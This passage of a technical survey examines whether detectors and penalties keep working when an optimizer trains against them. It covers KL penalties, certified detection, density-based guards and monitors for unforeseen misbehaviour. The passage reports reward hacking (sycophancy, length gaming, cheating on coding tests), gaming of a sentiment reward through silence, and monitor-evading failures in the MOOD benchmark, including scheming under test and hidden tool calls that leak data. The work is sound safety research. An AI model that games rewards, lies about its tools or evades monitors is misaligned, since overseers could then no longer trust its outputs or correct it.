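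## Does a detector still work once the optimizer is trained against it?

Subtracting a detector's score from the reward changes which inputs a search prefers. The highest penalized scores go to inputs that the proxy overrates and the detector accepts, so the search exploits errors in both. The penalty is safe if

λu(x) ≥ proxy(x) − true value(x)

for every input x that the search can reach, where u is the detector's score and λ is its weight. The penalized score then never exceeds the true value. MOPO's guarantee rests on a similar condition. A detector that is accurate on average may not meet it, because a single reachable exception is enough to break it, such as an ordinary input that the component overrates.

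Suppose 1% of a chatbot's possible answers exploit the reward model and get higher rewards than any ordinary answer, and a detector blocks 99% of these exploits. Then one answer in 10,000 is an exploit that gets through. Picking the highest-reward answer that passes the detector selects an exploit about 1% of the time with 100 candidates, 63% of the time with 10,000, and nearly always with 100,000. Reinforcement learning can be worse, because each update makes the rewarded answers more common.

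Keeping a monitor out of the training objective avoids most of this pressure, but some remains if developers discard flagged runs and train again. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes hypothetical developers whose training ideas produce a misaligned AI, one with the wrong goals, 90% of the time. They have a test that is right 90% of the time. If they keep training new AIs until one passes, the chance that it is aligned is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, compared with 10% without the test. Training an AI to pass the test offers no such assurance, because the AI may learn to pass without becoming aligned.

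This calculation assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same list of ideas. About 18% of runs pass, so keeping only those shifts the distribution of runs by log(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, which is very little optimization. But if none of the ideas work, 20 attempts still have an 88% chance of producing at least one misaligned AI that passes. Developers who keep whichever changes reduce the number of flags are also searching against the monitor by hand. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others are better left out, because the ones left out determine how well developers can still measure alignment.

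### Proofs that cover a whole region

Published detectors of adversarial inputs have often failed against searches designed to evade them. Certified detection is meant to rule out such failures with a proof that covers every input in a region, including any that a search would find there.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two density models, one for familiar images and one for outliers. The probability of class y is

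[p_in(x) × c(y|x) + p_out(x) × 1/M] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

where c(y|x) is the classifier's own probability, M is the number of classes, and p_in and p_out are the two densities. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and those for outliers are wider. Far from the training data the wider Gaussians dominate, and every class gets a probability close to 1/M.

For example, with ten classes, a classifier that is 100% confident everywhere, and two Gaussians centred on 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the combined confidence is 70% at x = 0, 38% at x = 2 and 10.4% at x = 4. Complete uncertainty would be 10%. Meinke and Hein prove that, beyond a distance they can calculate, the probability of any class is at most slightly above 1/M, where M is the number of classes. This corrects the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data.

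Meinke and Hein also prove an upper bound on their classifier's confidence throughout a ball around any chosen input. To test the bound's value, they chose balls around images of random noise where it kept their classifier's confidence to at most 1.1/M, where M is the number of classes. They then searched those balls for images that would fool other detectors, and every other detector failed on at least one dataset. The densities change the classifier's confidence but not which class it ranks first, and Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy.

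Random noise should be easy to reject. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) extended the guarantees to photographs by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second has an output between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence when each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount. Training then lowers that limit for outliers from a collection of 50 million images.

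Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence provably stays below 22.7% under any change within the 0.01 limit. A search within the same limit made both a classifier trained with outlier exposure and Meinke and Hein's earlier model overconfident.

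Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, even on CIFAR-10, but ordinary detection gets worse. Some training outliers resemble CIFAR-10 images, and forcing low confidence around all of them also lowers confidence on many familiar images. The classifier in the chimpanzee example was therefore trained to meet the limit only for the 80% of outliers where this was easiest.

An optimizer can move more than 0.01 away from every photograph that somebody has checked. Many moderately unusual inputs lie between the small balls around those photographs and the region far from all the data. These inputs have no useful guarantee, and a search that starts from familiar inputs reaches them before it reaches the far region.

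### The price of an unlikely answer

The KL penalty in RLHF is a novelty penalty in which the original chatbot defines what is familiar. Training maximizes

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the original one and β is again the penalty's weight. Setting the derivative to zero for each answer a, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives the best policy:

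π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, π₀, on evidence supplied by the reward.

A high enough reward can therefore make any answer common, unless the original chatbot had zero chance of giving it. Suppose β is 1 and the original chatbot gives a certain answer once in a million tries. If the reward for that answer is 10 higher than for all others, the answer makes up 2% of the new chatbot's answers. If the reward is 20 higher, it makes up 99.8%.

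*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the original policy's answers receive a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead raises the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 increases the average by about the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

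With an exponential tail (probability e^(−t)), the same two changes each raise the average reward by about 10 and add about 10 nats of KL divergence, so rare, huge rewards no longer raise the average with little divergence. If true quality is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence approaches zero and its quality returns to that of the original policy.

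The outlook is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The reward is quality V plus error X, and training reweights answers by exp((V + X)/β). This is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so training reweights quality and error separately. If both are normally distributed and quality has mean 0 and variance 1, average quality after training is 1/β however large the errors are, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) gives better answers.

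Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot. The team also searched for sequences of tokens with extreme rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible sequences, but found no evidence of the heavy tails that would make the penalty useless.

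Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normal with variance 1, and the proxy has random errors only when quality is between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality among these answers tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because an answer with higher quality needs a smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, further search eventually stops improving average quality.

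### An imitator that cannot rule things out

A KL penalty also depends on the policy it keeps the system close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a base policy that has learned to imitate trusted people. Suppose these people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1% because its data don't rule it out. The imitator still fits the people well, with a divergence of 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

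The paper's main theorem shows why new situations are especially risky. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about human behavior, and more to those with shorter programs. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts actions that maximize the reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two.

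If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original hypothesis. The total penalty for switching to reward maximization after the event is therefore at most Δ × log 2 nats, however long the behaviour lasts. For 30 extra bits, that is at most 21 nats. More data help only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

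They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

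GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original teacher's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as common or more so, even though the divergence per token was lower. The average divergence per token can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed completely.

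The experiment shows that a small KL budget can allow a lasting change that people would be unlikely to make. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the probabilities of all actions add up to less than 1, the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. An ensemble might approximate it, but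 Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, since it may leave out a hypothesis that matters.

### Penalizing unfamiliar states more heavily

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the penalty that holds a policy near a trusted one, but changes what the penalty measures and how fast it grows. The new penalty compares the states and actions that each policy visits, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

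They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)² over the base policy's visits, where w is the new policy's frequency of visiting a state-action pair divided by the base policy's. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising an event's probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ gives a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

The guarantee has a short proof. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. Then

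proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × z

where z also has mean 0 and variance 1. The new policy's average of z equals the base policy's average of (w − 1)z, which is at most √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives

average true reward ≥ (1/r) × [average proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

When r is 0.8 and the average proxy has risen by one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 means the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

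Developers can estimate the correlation r by judging a sample of the base policy's ordinary behaviour. But the sample will probably miss very rare states with huge errors, and these can make the true correlation much lower than the estimate.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² with a second network that learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They alternate between training this detector and training the policy, so the detector adapts as the policy changes. The guarantee holds only if the detector's estimates are accurate. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best weight for each penalty.

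| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Among the realistic tasks, the largest gain over the usual KL penalty was in glucose control, where penalizing actions did not improve on the base policy. In RLHF, the two ways of measuring familiarity are equivalent because each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. The advantage of χ² there was within the variation between runs. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states scored −10.24, better than either χ² penalty on states. Choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which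 a developer normally doesn't have.

### Training the detector against an attacker

A detector could instead train against a policy that is trying to evade it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this in two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker looks for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, while a smaller network called the Auditor learns to recognize them. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

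R + λ log A

minus a KL penalty, so it gains from high rewards that the Auditor accepts. The Auditor trains on people's preferred answers as genuine examples. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction in feature space. A store of past exploits that were hard to detect keeps it from forgetting them.

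In the second stage, an ordinary chatbot trains on the reward R × A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. In one test where genuine answers and exploits both had high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At those averages, with γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 for a genuine answer and to 0.04 for an exploit.

The method was tested on three known kinds of reward hacking: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and cheating to pass coding tests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

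| Training method | Sycophancy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Cheating on code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Reward alone | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

The Auditor reduced all three without the usual loss of usefulness. Helpfulness was 78.6 with the Auditor, compared with 79.2 with reward alone and 70.1 with a KL penalty. The chatbot also solved slightly more coding problems than with reward alone, but it still cheated nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

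The Auditor's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind of hacking it had trained on, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when it trained on coding and was tested on another kind, or the reverse. In a separate test on high-reward answers, it reportedly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. Those rates imply a higher AUROC, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same test data.

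Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage over the retrained reward model to continuous gating, and say that a policy can eventually find a way around a one-time fix. But the Auditor doesn't learn during the second stage either. They argue that its earlier training against the Hacker makes it robust to ordinary reinforcement learning, which puts less pressure on it. They did not train a fresh Hacker against the finished Auditor, which would test this claim more directly. They also did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters, or kinds of hacking beyond the three they had chosen in advance.

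## Can an acting system be kept within familiar states?

A robot's errors can build on one another, because each action determines the state in which it has to act next. A chatbot, by contrast, can start afresh with the next prompt after a bad answer.

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Even a policy with a small training error may reach a state that is absent from the expert's record. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that the policy then makes a larger error and moves on to more unfamiliar states.

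Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, a task lasts H steps, and each bad step costs 1. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected loss is at most roughly

min{H, εH²}

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, H. If a system errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. A system that never gets back on track loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the average loss is 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if the system recovered at once from every mistake. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth.

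Errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's actions would destabilize the other system, and the learner can't tell from the recorded data which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore destabilizes at least one of them. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem in this construction.

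### Why a check on the present state comes too late

A guard that allows only actions common in the training data may not stop this drift, because a familiar action can lead to a state with no familiar next action. Suppose many recorded cars enter an icy bend at 60 km/h, and each one skids differently. Entering the bend at that speed is familiar, so the guard allows it. Once the car is on the ice, every possible continuation is rare, so the guard has no familiar action to allow.

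Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, construct a similar trap for a planner that looks H steps ahead. The system moves along the whole numbers from 0, and the reward favours moving right. With H = 10, the data look like this:

- Single steps to the right from each position from 0 to 9, and to the left from each position from 0 to −9, make up 1/22 of the data each.
- Staying put at −10 makes up another 1/22.
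- At +10, the data contain 1,000 different actions, each with a share of only 1/22,000.

If the planner may only use actions with a share of at least 1/22, it finds ten permitted steps to the right and takes the first. The data contain no step back from position 1, so the system has to continue to +10, where every action is rare. If it had gone left, it could have stayed at −10 indefinitely. The planner fails even though it knows the exact dynamics and data distribution. Kang and colleagues show how to build such a trap for any planning horizon.

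### The lowest density on the path ahead

Their solution is the Lyapunov density model. It scores a state-action pair by the lowest density the system will have to cross from there on, if it takes the best available path. The score is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)]

where P is the density of the training data. A high score means that even the best path crosses a rare pair. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a controller can keep a system near a resting point.

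The score can be calculated by starting with G = −log P and repeatedly applying

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

where s′ is the state that follows from s and a. In the example, −log P is 3.1 for the common pairs and 10.0 for the rare ones at +10. The first pass raises the score for moving right from position 9 from 3.1 to 10.0. Each further pass carries the warning back by one position, so it reaches position 0 on the tenth pass. Moving left from 0 keeps its score of 3.1, so a limit of 3.2 permits only that direction.

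If a state-action pair's score G is at most −log c, some action in the next state has a score no higher, and the same is true at every later step. G is never below −log P, so a controller that always chooses such actions never reaches a pair with density below c. Kang and colleagues also prove that this is the loosest constraint with that guarantee. But it guarantees only familiarity, and they acknowledge that a learned model can still be wrong on familiar inputs. The threshold also depends on the choice of coordinates, as all density thresholds do.

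In practice, engineers have to estimate both the density and G from recorded transitions. For a system that settles within K steps, the guarantee then weakens to approximately

log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ log c − R K ε₁ exp(ε₂)/c − ε₂

Here ε₁ is the average error in fitting the recursion, ε₂ is the largest error in the log density, and R is the largest factor by which any sequence of actions can raise the density. If c = 0.01, R = 10, K = 20 and ε₂ = 0.1, then ε₁ = 0.00001 gives a guaranteed density of 0.7%, close to the intended 1%. Raising ε₁ to 0.001 lowers the guarantee to about two in a trillion, which is no protection. Dividing by c makes the bound very sensitive to small errors.

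Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model on three simulated tasks: moving the one-legged Hopper to a target, landing a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and controlling a patient's blood glucose. The datasets contained 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. At each step, a planner sampled 1,024 or 8,000 random actions and chose the best one that met the constraint. The planner rarely succeeded without a constraint. Constraints based on density or on disagreement among five dynamics models helped, but the Lyapunov density model gave the highest reward on all three tasks.

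Two details of the set-up favoured it. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the simpler limits could not detect trouble further on. For Hopper and the spacecraft, the team assigned artificially low densities to the points where episodes ended early, including falls and crashes, so the model learned partly from known failures and not only from what was common in the data.

### What a system gives up by staying familiar

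The density threshold determines how much a system can do. With a low threshold, Hopper fell over, and with a medium one it hopped to its target. With a high threshold it stood still, so it stayed within familiar states but didn't reach its target. The main comparison used the best threshold for each method, which a developer could find only by trying several on the real task.

Even a well-chosen threshold limits how much a system can improve, although the system can still combine familiar pieces in new ways. Suppose one recorded driver gets from A to B in 10 minutes and from B to C in 30, while another takes 25 and 12. A planner restricted to these road sections can get from A to C in 22 minutes, while the faster driver takes 37. But the planner can't use an unrecorded road that would take 15 minutes, even if that road is safe.

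The strictest rule would treat everything outside the training record as unknown. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, note that this is appealing for safety because the agent's behaviour within the record is already known, but it rules out any generalization. Engineers who want a more capable system have to let it sometimes enter states outside the record, while a separate detector monitors it.

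### Odd observations and changed dynamics

Such a detector can look for two kinds of change. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a sensory anomaly as a change in what the agent observes while the environment works as before. Sensor noise is one example. A semantic anomaly changes how the environment responds to actions. *DEEDEE* (2025) gives altered wind or gravity as examples.

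In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, using an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They altered observations in finished recordings but tested altered dynamics in live runs, because the agent's reactions affect which states it visits next. Several detectors were accurate on corrupted observations and on switches between regimes, but delayed observations and changes in the effect of actions remained difficult to detect. A delayed reading looks ordinary by itself, so a detector has to compare it with what the agent has done since.

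A detector's speed matters as well as its accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) measures detection delay and false alarms alongside the usual accuracy score, and finds that looking further ahead can change both the delay and the types of anomaly a detector catches. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) reports preliminary support from the CARLA driving simulator for a detector of subtle changes in dynamics.

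In all these tests, researchers changed the environment or the sensors. Haider and colleagues point out that an agent can also meet unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, because it explored too little in training. This case is closer to the shift caused by optimization, but they didn't test it either.

### Does detection prevent accidents?

Haider and colleagues tested whether good detection would leave enough time to act. Their simulated robot arm had learned to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. They then changed the box in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an accident if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

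Three detectors separated changed episodes from unchanged ones with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. The team then replayed each accident, freezing the arm one step earlier each time until freezing prevented the accident. A useful warning had to come before that point, which was on average 10 to 20 steps ahead of the accident, depending on the change.

The table gives the results for the best detector, which flags a step when an ensemble of dynamics models predicts the next state badly. Its threshold accepted 99% of ordinary steps.

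| Change to the box | AUROC | Accidents | Preventable by freezing | Accidents flagged in time (%) | Accident-free episodes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98 | 98 |
| 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43 | 56 |
| Replaced by a sphere | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81 | 98 |
| Placed near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75 | 52 |
| Moving by itself | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29 | 100 |

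On average, the detector flagged 65% of accidents in time, and the other two flagged 52% and 55%. The AUROC is a poor measure of timely detection because it counts every step of a changed episode, including those after the box has fallen, when a warning is useless.

All three detectors also flagged more than 80% of accident-free episodes on average. The box had in fact changed in those episodes, but the change did no serious harm. For example, the arm completed its task in 82 of the 100 episodes with the heavy box, so freezing it at every flag would have interrupted many successes. False alarms also become more likely as episodes get longer. If each ordinary step has an independent 1% chance of a flag, an episode of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one.

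No detector was best for everything. A simple nearest-neighbour check on single states warned in time of 92% of accidents near the table's edge, but only 10% of those with the heavy box, which looks normal until the arm tries to lift it.

### Responding to a flag

Stopping helps only if standing still is safe and the system has time to stop. Freezing the arm could have prevented nearly all accidents with the large box, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box, presumably because that box could leave the table even when the arm was still. A car braking from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, so a flag raised 50 metres before an obstacle comes too late. A stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

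Another option is to fall back on a simpler controller, but that controller has to work in the state that was flagged. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a second learned policy took over when none of the sampled actions met the constraint. It had trained on the same data, so it was also likely to be unreliable far from them. A hand-designed controller doesn't have this weakness if its designers understand the dynamics. In a stable system, doing nothing may be enough. On the system that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be hard to imitate, applying no control led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy they tried. Doing nothing would not work for a one-legged robot in mid-hop, because it would fall over.

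Asking a person for help requires an available expert and a system that stays safe while the expert decides what to do. These conditions are easier to meet during training than in use. In DAgger, a widely used training algorithm, an expert supplies the right actions for states the learner has reached, so that the next version has examples of how to recover. The expert must therefore know what to do in situations a competent person would have avoided.

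Gathering data in a new state makes it familiar for later visits but doesn't protect the system on the first. The kind of data also matters. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outwards from a central point unless something steers it back. If the data come from random actions centred on zero, the system can remain in the densest region only very close to the centre. If they come from a noisy controller that steers towards the centre, it can remain in most of that region. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation avoids severe compounding of errors when the expert stabilizes the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Records that include small disturbances and recoveries are therefore more useful than nearly identical successful runs.

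### Watching outcomes instead

A guard can also compare results instead of measuring familiarity. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) applies this to a learned optimizer, a neural network that has learned to train other networks by proposing changes to their weights. The learned optimizer and stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, each take ten steps from the same starting point. The guard measures the loss of both results on ten fresh batches of data, keeps the better one and repeats the comparison from there. The learned optimizer can therefore take over again if it later does better.

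Vítků and colleagues' learned optimizer was trained on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It worked well at first on that same network and dataset, but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, and the guard switched to the standard method. A detector that checked only the dataset and the type of network would have missed this failure. It would also have needed to check the length of the run, which was much longer than the 100-step runs the optimizer was trained on.

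The guard also kept the learned optimizer when it did well on unfamiliar data. On a new dataset of points arranged in spirals, standard training got stuck at a poor solution, but the learned optimizer got past it. After 50,000 steps, the guarded combination was significantly better than either method alone. A guard that blocked the learned optimizer on unfamiliar datasets would have prevented this improvement.

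If the guard can compare losses exactly, every result it keeps is at least as good as the standard method's. Vítků and colleagues use this to prove that the combination converges whenever the loss meets certain conditions, including a form of convexity. But the comparison is noisy with only ten batches. On another dataset, training began to diverge after about 20,000 steps because the differences in loss had become smaller than the noise, so the guard often kept the worse result. Taking more steps per round and using more batches per comparison fixed this.

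Comparing outcomes in this way requires a system that can try both options and discard the worse one. A training program can do this by restoring the old weights, but a robot can't undo a fall. The robot could compare the options in a simulation, but then the guard would be only as reliable as the dynamics model.

The guard also has to measure the outcome that matters. In the earlier worked example, a guard that compared proxy scores would still rank the disastrous x = 10 above x = 1. It would reject x = 10 only if it could measure the true value.

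## Do novelty detectors catch misbehaviour that nobody foresaw?

When nobody can measure the true objective, a guard can't work by comparing outcomes, so a monitor has to judge a system by its behaviour. Developers can't list in advance every form bad behaviour might take. Novelty detectors look well suited to this job because they need only examples of acceptable behaviour.

Behaviour can change without warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing their network size. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was abrupt.

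In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road, which let the cars on the motorway move faster. Because those cars outnumbered the stopped ones, the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because some cars never got onto the motorway. The smaller agents' results showed no sign of this behaviour.

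### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues turned the problem into a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector scores policies by how much they differ from a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable. To provide correct answers for comparison, one researcher labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

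Their detectors run both policies in the simulator and compare the probabilities of their actions at each step. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where P and Q are the two policies' action distributions and M is the average of P and Q. If one policy brakes with probability 10% and the other with probability 90%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of 0, and the maximum is 0.69. The Hellinger distance is a similar measure. The detector then reduces the whole run to one number, either the mean over all steps or the range. The table gives the AUROC for each detector.

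| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
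| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task. The best detector varied by task, so a developer who didn't know what failure to expect would have had no basis for choosing one. On the task with the stopped cars, both means were close to chance. The range did better, perhaps because a brief but large departure from the trusted policy barely changes an average over 270 steps.

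The samples are also very small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make only 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.810 means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

Distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm either. The trusted policy's reward is acceptable but not the highest possible, so a policy that improved on it would also look anomalous. Pan and colleagues suggest adding such a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the agent would then optimize against it.

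### Seven failures missing from the training data

Monitors for chatbots usually judge one conversation at a time. Feng and colleagues built their May 2026 benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), to test such monitors on failures absent from their safety training. The training set has 85,164 conversations based on prompts from a public dataset. A language model wrote an answer to each prompt, with the level of harmful intent in the answer specified in advance. A second model then rated the actual harm, and the conversation was labelled safe or unsafe based on that rating.

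The test data contain seven other kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules
- lies about tools, such as claiming that a failed call succeeded
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly sending a user's data to a third party
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's reasoning mentions that it may be under test and it changes its behaviour to serve a malicious long-term plan
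- extreme sycophancy
- attempts to control the user, inspired by the Bing chatbot that told a reporter to leave his wife

A language model searched samples of the training set for these failures. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were wrong.

The basic monitor is a safety classifier, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two novelty scores. One is the perplexity of the conversation under a model trained on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the classifier's features for the conversation and its features for safe training conversations. The combined score is

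classifier score + λ × novelty score

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so tuning didn't use the unseen failures. Each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so about 22 conversations determined it. The table gives recall in percent for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The last two rows are averages.

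| Failure | Classifier | Five classifiers | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lies about tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
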